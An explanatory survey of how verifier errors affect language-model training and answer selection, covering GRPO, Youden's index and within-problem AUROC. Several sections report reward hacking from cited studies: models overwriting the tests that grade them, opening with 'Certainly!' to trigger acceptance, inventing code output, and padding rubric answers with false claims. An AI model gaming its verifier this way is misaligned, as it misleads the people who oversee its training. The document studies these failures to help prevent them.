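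1. The generator writes a group of candidates for one problem, for example eight.
2. The verifier gives each candidate a reward, usually 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result is the candidate's advantage.
4. The program adjusts the generator so that candidates with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely.

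If the verifier accepts two of the eight candidates, each accepted candidate has an advantage of 1.73 and each rejected candidate has an advantage of −0.58. If it accepts all eight or none, every advantage is zero and the generator learns nothing from that problem. This method is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), and most of the experiments below use it or a close variant.

### Training on filtered solutions

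A simpler method trains a model to imitate the solutions that the verifier accepts. The share of wrong solutions in this dataset is 1 minus the verifier's precision. The hypothetical verifier with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 20% checked 100 candidates for each of three problems, which had pass rates of 80%, 50% and 10%. It accepted 158 solutions, of which 32 (20%) were wrong. More than half of the wrong solutions were for the hardest problem. If a developer keeps an equal number of accepted solutions per problem so that hard problems are well represented, the share of wrong solutions rises to 30%.

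Even a few bad examples may matter if they teach a model to fool the verifier. Gupta and Joshi report on *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa and colleagues, 2026), where models could overwrite the tests that graded them. Six models first learned from example solutions, 1.2% of which exploited the tests. During later reinforcement learning, two of the six began exploiting the tests within 100 steps, and their true performance collapsed. Two of eight models also found the exploit without any examples, but their performance only stalled. These numbers are too small to show that the examples made exploitation more likely, though they may have made it more damaging. Filtering the examples by true correctness removed the behaviour that models had learned from them.

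### Random errors slow learning

Suppose the verifier's errors depend only on whether a candidate is correct. A correct candidate then earns an average reward equal to the TPR, and a wrong one earns the FPR. The expected difference is

TPR − FPR

This quantity, known as Youden's index, is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0.7 for the hypothetical one above. When it is positive, correct candidates receive more reward on average than wrong ones, so training makes them more common. At zero, training favors neither, and below zero it makes the generator worse.

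Rad and colleagues show that dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, changes the size of this difference but not its sign. The average advantage of correct candidates then exceeds that of wrong ones by (TPR − FPR)/σ. On a problem with a pass rate of 50%, this gap is 1.4 with the hypothetical verifier and 2 with a perfect one. At a pass rate of 10%, the gaps are 1.6 and 3.3. The same error rates slow learning by about 30% on the first problem and by more than half on the second.

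If w is the probability of a wrong answer and η the learning rate, their model of training is

rate of change of w = −η × (TPR − FPR)/σ × w²(1 − w)²

Whenever the verifier accepts correct answers at a higher rate than wrong ones (TPR > FPR), the generator's share of wrong answers, w, falls towards zero. The verifier's errors therefore affect how fast the generator learns but not its final accuracy. But if w starts at 1, it stays there, so a generator that never solves a problem can't learn to solve it this way.

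To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python tasks with artificial errors in the rewards. Accuracy on new tasks rose when the TPR exceeded the FPR, did not improve when the two were equal, and fell when the TPR was lower. Real training runs have a limited number of steps, though, so slower learning can still lower final accuracy.

In other experiments, tolerance for wrong rewards varied by model. Gupta and Joshi cite Lv and colleagues (2025), who reversed the rewards on 40% of training questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed only 30%, which gives an index of 0.4, where the formula predicts slow learning at worst. The formula evidently omits some factor that depends on the generator.

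### When the generator can repeat an accepted error

The FPR is an average over many kinds of wrong answer, and training changes how common each kind is. Suppose 30% of a generator's answers are correct, 10% are wrong answers the verifier always accepts, and 60% are wrong answers it always rejects. The verifier also rejects a random fifth of the correct answers. Its TPR is 80% and its FPR is 14% (10 out of 70), so the index is fairly high, at 0.66.

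Yet the exploitable wrong answers earn a reward of 1 every time, while correct ones earn 0.8 on average. In a simple model where answers with a higher average reward always become more common relative to the others, training first replaces the rejected answers with both correct and exploitable ones. Once the rejected answers are gone, the verifier accepts every remaining wrong answer, so the FPR is 100% and the index is −0.2. Further training then replaces correct answers with wrong ones. If the verifier accepted every correct answer, both kinds would earn the same, and the rewards would not favor either.

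Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call a verifier's errors systematic if they depend on features of the question or answer, and random if they don't. They added both types to a verifier that otherwise graded answers to long decimal sums correctly, then trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B with it.

| Planted error | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reverses verdicts at random, at moderate rates | Rises more slowly to a similar level |
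| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Rises more slowly to a similar level |
| Accepts numbers close to the right one | Stalls at a lower level |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | Stalls at a lower level |
| Accepts any output containing "python" | Collapses to nearly zero |

Gupta and Joshi report accuracy of 85.6% with the correct verifier, 64.3% with the "Certainly" error and 0.6% with the "python" error. With the "Certainly" error, the generator learned to open with "Certainly!" and then mostly reasoned as before. Once every output contained the word, the verifier accepted everything and learning stopped. With the "python" error, the generator learned to write code that it couldn't run and to invent the output. For example, it gave −33.054 as the answer to 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which is 79.637.

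Egashira and colleagues explain the contrast by measuring, before training, how often the generator produces the trigger and whether its outputs are more or less accurate with the trigger than without it. Common triggers lead to collapse if they are associated with wrong answers and to a stall if they are associated with correct ones. Rare triggers associated with wrong answers tend to disappear during training.

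The verifier's initial false positive rate (FPR) poorly predicted how much its errors would harm the generator. A verifier that accepted approximations on only one side of the right number had a lower initial FPR than one that accepted them on both sides, but training with it produced a less accurate generator. The generator probably learned from the one-sided error to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

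Real errors may be harder to exploit than planted ones. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models from three families with ordinary, incomplete software tests. The share of rewarded programs that were wrong stayed flat in two families and fell in the third. Gupta and Joshi report that the incomplete tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on held-out tasks by only 0.2. The errors were concentrated in tasks with weak tests, so no single exploit worked across tasks. Only about half of the reward given in error went to programs with real bugs, which may also have limited the harm.

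### When acceptance rises and correctness falls

The training reward can't show whether a generator is improving, because wrong answers that the verifier accepts receive the same reward as correct ones. Suppose the verifier accepts every correct answer, its acceptance rate rises from 50% to 60%, and the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 30% to 45%. The reward rises, but the share of all the generator's answers that are correct falls from 35% to 33%.

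*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that correctness falls whenever the loss from a growing share of wrong answers among those accepted outweighs the gain from higher acceptance. One pressure towards wrong answers comes from those already accepted, and it strengthens as their share grows. Another arises when a change that makes correct answers more likely relative to rejected ones increases the likelihood of exploitable answers even more. This second effect can also reverse and protect correctness.

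In a simulated one-step choice problem, they varied the share of accepted answers that were wrong at the start.

| Initial wrong share of accepted answers | Course of correctness as acceptance rises |
|---|---|
| 10% | Rises throughout |
| 30% | Rises, then falls |
| 50% | Falls throughout |

The outcome also depends on how updates to one kind of answer affect the others, so these shares are not general thresholds. The 30% case could mislead a developer, because an early check against correct answers would show real improvement.

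They also tested a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, on replacing digits according to rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint with those two right and the rest wrong. Before reinforcement learning, the model trained on equal numbers of correct answers and wrong answers that the verifier would accept. After 20 rounds, the verifier accepted 99.4% of its answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The experiment shows that training can fail this badly, but copying the hint was much easier than doing the task, so it doesn't show how common such failures are.

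The verifier's verdicts alone cannot reveal the problem in general, because they would be the same if every accepted answer were correct. Moya and colleagues therefore checked whether accepted answers were actually correct and used the results to adjust the training updates. Auditing one accepted answer in four raised final correctness to 95.2%, close to the 97.2% from auditing all of them.

Using a correct verifier at some steps helped in the arithmetic experiments too. Using it at every tenth step mostly fixed the stalls, but preventing a collapse required using it at every second step.

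### A weak and a strong verifier in training

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared two existing models as training verifiers for open-ended medical and science questions. Each question had a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as facts a good answer should mention. The verifier decided which criteria an answer met, and the reward was those criteria's share of the total weight.

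The generator was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The weak verifier was GPT-4o-mini, and the strong one was the open model gpt-oss-120b. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 supplied reference verdicts but was not used in training.

| Measure | Weak verifier | Strong verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with panel, medical | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with panel, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Newly credited criteria that the panel rejected, medical | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
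| Newly credited criteria that the panel rejected, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| HealthBench score after medical training | Peaks at 0.293, then falls | Still rising at 0.316 |

The third and fourth rows cover only criteria that the verifier had not credited 25 training steps earlier, and they count an error only if all three panel members rejected the criterion. The rates are much higher than the verifiers' overall error rates because they measure only what training has just added. During training with the weak verifier, its reward rose sharply while the panel's levelled off. With the strong verifier, the two rewards rose together.

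HealthBench is a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Under the weak verifier, the generator's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, although the training reward alone gave no reason to stop training.

The weak verifier's published false positive and false negative percentages on science questions are 19.8% and 4.4%. These add up to 100% with the 75.8% agreement, so they are shares of all verdicts. The usual false positive rate is a share of only the criteria that answers failed to meet, so it must be higher than 19.8%.

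Judges who were not given the rubric rated the answers lower in overall quality after training, even with the stronger verifier. On a seven-point scale, medical answers fell by 2.26 points under the weak verifier and 0.95 under the strong one, and science answers fell by 1.65 and 0.31. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something, so the generator learned to write longer answers that covered more points but contained more false claims. HealthBench also mostly rewards what an answer includes, which may be why its scores rose while these ratings fell.

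Mahmoud and colleagues ran each main setting only once, and the two verifiers differ in more than accuracy, so the size of the effect is uncertain. They found the same rise in wrongly credited criteria when they repeated the medical setting with the weak verifier, using generators of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The panel could also make the same errors as the verifiers, although it agreed with medical and science experts about as well as human graders agree with each other.

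### Seven ways to degrade an exact verifier

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) avoid the need for a panel by choosing a task with a computable true score. A set of rules allows or blocks an AI agent's action based on ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. The generator must explain the decision by naming the features behind it. A program can calculate exactly which features matter, and the true score rewards naming those and no others.

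The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model for 150 steps with the exact verifier and with seven degraded ones. The model scored 0.73 before this training. Where the table gives two scores for one setting, they come from two runs.

| Verifier | Flaw | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0.84, 0.91 |
| Outcome only | Checks the decision and ignores the reasons | 0.71 |
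| Sufficiency | Ignores superfluous features if the named ones settle the decision | 0.67, 0.64 |
| Recall only | Rewards relevant features without penalizing irrelevant ones | 0.69 |
| Noisy reading | Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.82 |
| | Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.68, 0.65 |
| | Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.64 |
| Coarse categories | Confuses related features | 0.84, 0.81 |
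| Outdated rules | Lacks one of the rules | 0.88, 0.84 |
| LLM judge | Uses a language model to read the explanation | 0.87 |

With the sufficiency verifier, the generator learned to list more features, and one explanation named eight when only three mattered. The verifier's average score reached 0.94 in the first run while the true score fell to 0.67. The outcome-only verifier soon accepted every explanation, so 137 of the 150 steps gave the generator nothing to learn from.

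The verifier with outdated rules often gave the wrong score but still ranked most explanations correctly. GRPO learns from comparisons within a group, so Arunkumar and colleagues measure how often a verifier prefers the worse of two explanations. This rate, multiplied by the share of training steps that gave a signal, predicted most of the damage. When this product was equal, verifiers that overrate answers did 2.3 times as much damage as those that underrate them.

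That comparison depends on the adjustment. In the raw scores, misreading 15% of features did about as much harm as the sufficiency flaw. (With ten features, this error rate affects about 80% of explanations, so it is far from mild.)

The direction of the effect replicated more consistently than its size. In ten runs with different software and settings, training with the sufficiency verifier always produced a worse generator than exact training, and in seven the difference was more than twice its standard error. The gap was between 0.02 and 0.10, compared with 0.22 in the original experiment. The extra damage from overrating also reappeared, but with an interval from 1.0 to 10.5 times. No generator was larger than 4 billion parameters, and the encouraging result for the LLM judge comes from a single run.

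### Are false acceptances worse than false rejections?

Verifiers in use differ in whether they more often accept wrong answers or reject correct ones. Gupta and Joshi's survey of 58 studies includes measurements from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai and colleagues, 2025) and *Noise-Corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri and colleagues, 2026). The rule-based checker below compares the final answer with an answer key, which developers often have for training problems. It can reject a correct answer written in a different form, such as 0.5 when the key has 1/2.

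| Verifier | Source | FPR | Correct answers rejected | TPR − FPR | TPR/FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | Cai and colleagues | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 | Unlimited |
| Language model | Cai and colleagues | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 | 2.5 |
| Reward model AceMath-7B-RM | El Mansouri and colleagues | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 | 30 |

If errors were random, the language model and the reward model would train a generator at broadly similar speeds, because their TPR − FPR values are close. The ratio TPR/FPR matters for selecting answers or filtering training data, and the reward model's ratio is far better. However, its FPR was measured on artificially corrupted answers, and a generator's own mistakes may be harder to detect.

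A low FPR on a fixed test also doesn't guarantee that a verifier is safe to train against. Gupta and Joshi cite Tiwari and colleagues (2026), who trained a generator against a process reward model and found that 43% of the reward gain disappeared when they rephrased the solutions. Gupta and Joshi also cite Agrawal and colleagues (2026), who found that using a process reward model as the reward cut a small model's GSM8K accuracy from 71% to 31%. Some language-model judges accept answers with no content, and generators have learned to produce such answers.

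Studies of random verifier errors disagree about whether false acceptances or false rejections do more harm in training. Gupta and Joshi report that in two settings of a Python experiment by Rad and colleagues, the verifier's true positive rate exceeded its false positive rate by 0.3. The generator scored 14.6 when most errors were false acceptances and 16.0 when most were false rejections, compared with 20.8 without errors. Mitsuhashi and colleagues (2026), as cited by Arunkumar and colleagues, added random errors to GSM8K training and found false rejections more damaging.

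Problem difficulty may explain the disagreement. We can use Rad and colleagues' formula to compare two verifiers that both have an index of 0.8. One accepts every correct answer and 20% of wrong ones, while the other rejects every wrong answer and 20% of correct ones.

| Pass rate | Advantage gap, perfect verifier | With false acceptances | With false rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 | 1.8 | 2.9 |
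| 90% | 3.3 | 2.9 | 1.8 |

On hard problems, most candidates are wrong, so false acceptances add more noise to the rewards than false rejections do. The reverse is true on easy problems. The Python tasks were hard for Rad and colleagues' generator, while GSM8K is easy for many models, so both results fit the formula. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

For systematic errors, the evidence is clearer that false acceptances are more dangerous than false rejections, because a generator can learn to produce the wrong answers that the verifier accepts. It can often learn to avoid false rejections. When Egashira and colleagues made the verifier reject every answer in English, Qwen switched to Chinese and kept improving at arithmetic. But if a verifier rejects all answers to one type of problem, the generator gets no signal from those problems and can't learn to solve them.

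Ordinary false rejections can also do lasting harm. Gupta and Joshi report that Xu and colleagues (*TinyV*, 2026) had a small language model recheck answers that a rule-based checker rejected, which raised final accuracy from 51.8% to 54.5%. But each recheck could accept a wrong answer, and the small model's false positive rate is unreported.

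## When does a verdict stop carrying information?

An acceptance multiplies the odds that a candidate is correct by TPR/FPR, so it carries no information when this ratio is 1. When the ratio is below 1, acceptance is misleading because accepted candidates are correct less often than average. This can happen on a problem where the verifier's judgments reflect a common misconception.

A rejection multiplies the odds that a candidate is correct by (1 − TPR)/(1 − FPR), and it can be informative even when an acceptance is not. Suppose 70% of candidates are correct, and the verifier has a TPR of 98% and an FPR of 83%. An acceptance multiplies the odds by only 1.2, which raises the probability of correctness from 70% to 73%. A rejection lowers it to 22%, but the verifier rejects only 6.5% of candidates.

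### Three ways for verifier gain to vanish

With p for the pass rate, t for the TPR, f for the FPR and s for the share of candidates the verifier accepts, verifier gain (precision minus pass rate) is tp/s − p, or p(t − s)/s. Since s = tp + f(1 − p), the difference t − s equals (1 − p)(t − f). Therefore

gain = p(1 − p)(TPR − FPR) / acceptance rate

The gain is zero if the generator is always wrong, if it is always right, or if the verifier accepts correct and wrong answers at the same rate. The next table keeps the TPR at 98% and uses the two FPRs that Zhou and colleagues measured for Qwen2.5-72B on wrong solutions from a weak and a strong generator.

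| Pass rate | FPR | Odds multiplier | Acceptance rate | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 32% | 3.1 | 78% | 18 |
| 70% | 83% | 1.2 | 93.5% | 3 |
| 1% | 32% | 3.1 | 33% | 2 |
| 99% | 32% | 3.1 | 97% | 0.7 |

The last three gains are all small, but they require different responses. With an FPR of 83%, the developer needs a better verifier. At a pass rate of 1%, the verifier triples the odds that an accepted candidate is correct, but nearly all accepted candidates are still wrong, so the developer needs a better generator. At a pass rate of 99%, the verifier removes two thirds of the errors, and whether that justifies running it depends on how much harm an error does.

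The acceptance rate matters too. A verifier that accepts 20% of correct candidates and 5% of wrong ones has a TPR − FPR of 15 points, the same as the verifier in the second row. Its odds multiplier is 4, so at a pass rate of 70% its gain is 20 points instead of 3. However, it accepts only 15.5% of candidates, so the system has to draw six times as many for each acceptance as it would with the second-row verifier.

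### Tasks that are easier to check than to solve

Verification has a clear advantage when a solution is hard to find but quick to check. Completing a Sudoku grid may take a long search, but checking it only requires looking for repeated digits in each row, column and box. In 3SAT, a logic puzzle, the solver must find true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of conditions. A verifier can substitute the proposed values and check each condition.

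*When Does Verification Pay Off?* finds that verification produced larger gains on Sudoku, 3SAT, GSM8K and AIME than on its other five datasets. Verifiers were also more accurate on those four, relative to how accurately models solved the problems. Both results held whether models judged their own solutions, those of models in the same family or those of models in other families. The other five datasets cover matrix multiplication, commonsense questions, graduate-level science questions (GPQA), and the science and social science parts of MMLU. According to the paper, checking an answer to a knowledge question takes essentially the same knowledge as answering it. For a question about which enzyme a drug blocks, a verifier without that knowledge can't determine whether the proposed answer is right.

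The multiple-choice format of the knowledge questions may also contribute, because wrong answers match more often. But format can't be the whole explanation, because matrix multiplication has open-ended answers and also shows smaller gains. Contrary to the paper's claim, there is a shortcut for checking a matrix product. To test whether AB = C, a verifier can multiply both sides by a random vector, which takes far less work than recomputing the product when the matrices are large. A language model would have to think of this, and it saves little on small matrices.

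A similar contrast appears within programming. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had two open models judge their own programs with a single "Yes" or "No". The problems were algorithmic puzzles from LiveCodeBench and practical tasks from BigCodeBench that use software libraries. The paper reports pass rates, acceptance rates and balanced accuracy, and the other figures below are derived from these.

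| Model and benchmark | Pass rate | TPR | FPR | Odds multiplier | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, LiveCodeBench | 55% | 80% | 31% | 2.6 | 21 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, BigCodeBench | 40% | 82% | 65% | 1.3 | 6 |
| gpt-oss-20b, LiveCodeBench | 80% | 50% | 24% | 2.1 | 9 |
| gpt-oss-20b, BigCodeBench | 46% | 55% | 32% | 1.7 | 14 |

Both models' acceptances were less informative on BigCodeBench. This would make sense if judging a library call depends on remembering how the library works, but the benchmarks differ in other ways too. The gain for gpt-oss-20b was nevertheless larger on BigCodeBench, because 80% of its LiveCodeBench programs were already correct. (These gains pool all problems, so they probably overstate the improvement on a single problem.)

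#### The cost of a better check

These one-word verdicts take little compute, but the models might judge better if they reasoned first. For gpt-oss-20b, reasoning would have taken about 1,100 tokens per candidate. Running tests is more reliable still, but someone has to write the tests and set up an environment for them.

A system could save money by running an expensive check only when a cheaper one gives a doubtful verdict. Campos and colleagues tested whether a model's confidence in its verdict predicts whether the verdict is right. The AUROC was 0.67 on LiveCodeBench and 0.55 on BigCodeBench for Qwen3-Coder-30B, and 0.57 and 0.60 for gpt-oss-20b. Predictors trained on the models' internal activations reached up to 0.83 on LiveCodeBench. But the predictors trained on LiveCodeBench for Qwen3-Coder-30B did no better than chance on BigCodeBench.

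### Recognizing a fact without being able to recall it

Some facts are easier for a model to check than to produce. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) asked GPT 5.4 for the scores of old basketball games. For games from around 2013, it gave the right score half the time. When the question included a proposed score, it accepted 80% of correct scores and 12% of wrong ones, so an acceptance raised the odds that a score was correct by a factor of 6.7.

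Suppose two people disagree about the score of one of these games and one of them is right. If the model's verdicts on the two proposed scores are independent, it accepts only the correct one 70% of the time and only the wrong one 2.4% of the time. The rest of the time, it accepts both or neither.

This seems to contradict the finding that checking has little advantage over answering on knowledge questions. That may be because a multiple-choice question already shows the correct answer, so the model can answer by recognizing it, as it does when checking. The basketball question has no options, so the model must recall the score.

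Training experiments support the distinction between recognition and recall. Davidson and colleagues taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease. The models learned to verify the facts before they could produce them. After further training on unrelated facts, their ability to verify declined more slowly than their ability to answer.

The wrong proposals in these tests were altered versions of the right answers, and how easily a model rejects them depends on the alteration. Davidson and colleagues point out that a model can reject "Banana" as the capital of France more easily than "London". A model's own wrong answers may be harder to reject than either, so the basketball result doesn't show that GPT 5.4 could filter its own mistakes.

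The advantage also depends on how much has been written about a fact. The same study covered stock prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For the most obscure facts, models could neither answer nor verify. For facts with more coverage, they could verify but often not answer, and for the best-known facts they could do both. In terms of the gain formula, the verifier can't tell right answers from wrong ones for the most obscure facts, and few errors remain to remove for the best-known ones. A developer can't rely on the model to decline to judge answers about obscure facts. GPT 5.4 Nano, a small model, refused most questions about poorly covered facts but still gave verdicts on proposed answers.

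#### How accurate does a fact checker have to be?

Accepting everything is highly accurate when few proposals are wrong, so Davidson and colleagues count a verifier as useful only if it beats the better of two trivial strategies, accepting everything and rejecting everything. If a is the share of wrong proposals, the condition is

(1 − a) × TPR + a × (1 − FPR) > the larger of a and 1 − a

With the rates for the basketball games, GPT 5.4 is 84% accurate when half of the proposals are wrong, well above the required 50%. When 10% are wrong, it is 81% accurate, below the required 90%. It meets the requirement only if between about 19% and 87% of proposals are wrong.

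The verifier's verdicts can carry information even when following them produces more labelling errors than accepting every proposal. If 10% of proposals are wrong, an acceptance raises the probability that a proposal is correct from 90% to 98%, but two thirds of rejected proposals are also correct. Someone who must label every proposal true or false would therefore do better to ignore the verifier. It would still help someone who can discard a rejected proposal and ask for another, so the odds multiplier is the better test for best-of-n selection.

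#### Facts that change

A verifier may accept an answer that used to be correct. When Davidson and colleagues replaced an invented fact with a new version and trained models on it, the models gave the new answer but accepted both the old and new ones. If a verifier accepts the old answer as readily as the new one, its verdict doesn't help choose between them, however well it rejects other errors.

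GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models showed a milder form of this with the weekly Billboard song chart. They were worse at rejecting a song that had held the same rank in a nearby week than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. The difference was largest when the song had held that rank one week away.

### When a score tracks the problem instead of the answer

A verifier can look informative across a benchmark even if its verdicts are useless on every problem in it. Suppose a generator writes 100 candidates for each of two problems, and 90 are correct on the easy problem and 10 on the hard one. The verifier accepts a random 90% of the candidates for the easy problem and 10% for the hard one, without using their content. On average, 82% of the accepted candidates are correct, compared with 50% of all candidates, but within each problem an accepted candidate is no more likely to be correct than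 a rejected one.

| Problem | Correct accepted | Wrong accepted | Odds multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 81 of 90 | 9 of 10 | 1 |
| Hard | 1 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 1 |
| Both together | 82 of 100 | 18 of 100 | 4.6 |

The verifier adds nothing on either problem, although the pooled figures show an apparent gain of 32 points. If it gave every candidate a score of 0.9 on one problem and 0.1 on the other, its pooled AUROC would be 0.90.

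Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, splits the pooled AUROC into two parts:

pooled AUROC = λ × (AUROC within problems) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC between problems)

Here λ is the share of correct–wrong pairs in which both candidates answer the same problem. In the example, λ is 18%, and the score's AUROC is 0.5 (chance) on those pairs and 0.99 on the rest, so the pooled AUROC is 0.90. With one candidate per problem, λ is zero, so the pooled AUROC provides no direct evidence about whether a score can choose between candidates for the same problem.

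Problem difficulty alone can predict correctness well on real data. Bulut predicted whether each of 192,315 DeepSeek-R1 solutions was correct, using only the pass rate of the other attempts at the same problem. Most problems had just one other attempt. The predictions reached an AUROC of 0.873 without using the text of the question or the solution.

Bulut then tested a predictor that uses a model's internal activations after only four tokens of its solution. Its AUROC was 0.849 when pooled across MATH problems, but 0.496 within problems, no better than chance, on the 22 problems with enough correct and wrong solutions to compare. A high pooled score therefore doesn't guarantee that a predictor can tell correct from wrong solutions to the same problem. A judge that reads a whole solution has much more information, so this result doesn't mean that judges are equally poor.

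Scores based on the generator's own token probabilities lose some of their apparent value in the same way. *Token-Level Verification under Controlled Evaluation* examines entropy, which measures how uncertain the generator was about each token. On hard mathematics problems, entropy-based verifiers appeared to reach an AUROC above 0.80, but this fell to between 0.60 and 0.75 when comparisons were made only within each problem. These values were only 0.00 to 0.17 higher than those the same procedure gave with shuffled labels.

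Part of the remaining score came from choosing, after seeing the labels, whether high or low entropy indicated correctness. This turns an AUROC of 0.3 into 0.7, so even a random score tends to look better than chance. With the direction fixed in advance, the AUROC for final-token entropy fell from 0.72–0.75 to 0.47–0.48.

Campos and colleagues found a similar drop for code. When they trained predictors of program correctness on one programming language and applied them to another, AUROC was 0.67–0.81 pooled but 0.58–0.64 within problems. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, the probability of answering "Yes" had an AUROC of 0.755 pooled and 0.629 within problems. At a pass rate of 50%, best-of-2 selection would gain 13 points based on the pooled figure, but 6 based on the within-problem figure.

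A score that mainly tracks difficulty can still be useful for deciding which problems need an expensive check or a stronger generator.

### Measuring the error rates on a labelled sample

A developer can estimate a verifier's TPR and FPR by labelling a few hundred candidates. As Han recommends, the wrong answers in the sample should come from the generator itself, not from planted errors or another model. The problems should resemble those the system will face, and the verifier should use its final prompt and threshold.

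Suppose the generator writes eight candidates for each of 40 problems, and 224 of the 320 are correct. The verifier accepts 220 of the correct candidates and 80 of the 96 wrong ones. Its TPR is 98%, its FPR is 83%, and the odds multiplier is 1.18. If the candidates were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the multiplier would run from about 1.08 to 1.29, so the verdicts would carry some information, but not much.

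Candidates for the same problem often share an error, so they are not independent. If the 96 wrong candidates come from 20 problems and the verifier treats all the wrong answers to a problem alike, they provide only 20 separate observations. The margin of error for the false positive rate then grows from about 8 points to 16. Campos and colleagues allow for this by repeatedly drawing whole problems at random and recalculating the result each time. With a fixed labelling budget, adding problems is therefore usually better than adding candidates for the same ones.

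The developer should also check that the verifier isn't just recognizing easy problems. A simple way is to pair one correct candidate with one wrong candidate for each problem that has both, then count how often the verifier accepts only the correct one and how often it accepts only the wrong one. If the verifier ignores the candidates, the two counts should be roughly equal. With a TPR of 98% and an FPR of 83% on every problem, and independent verdicts, the verifier would accept only the correct candidate in about 17 pairs out of 100 and only the wrong one in about 2. In the rest, it would give both candidates the same verdict, which doesn't help in choosing between them.

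Because error rates can vary between problems, a single TPR and FPR may summarize them poorly. Iyengar fits one model with fixed rates and one with varying rates to half of each problem's labelled samples, then keeps the model that better predicts success on the full set.

A verifier's TPR is hardest to measure on the most difficult problems, because it can't be estimated for a problem when none of the sampled candidates is correct. Using the TPR from easier problems would probably overstate it, since verifiers tend to reject more correct answers as problems get harder. The developer also may not know whether the model can produce a correct answer at all. Zero correct answers in 8 attempts is compatible with a pass rate as high as 31%, while zero in 64 lowers that limit to about 5%.
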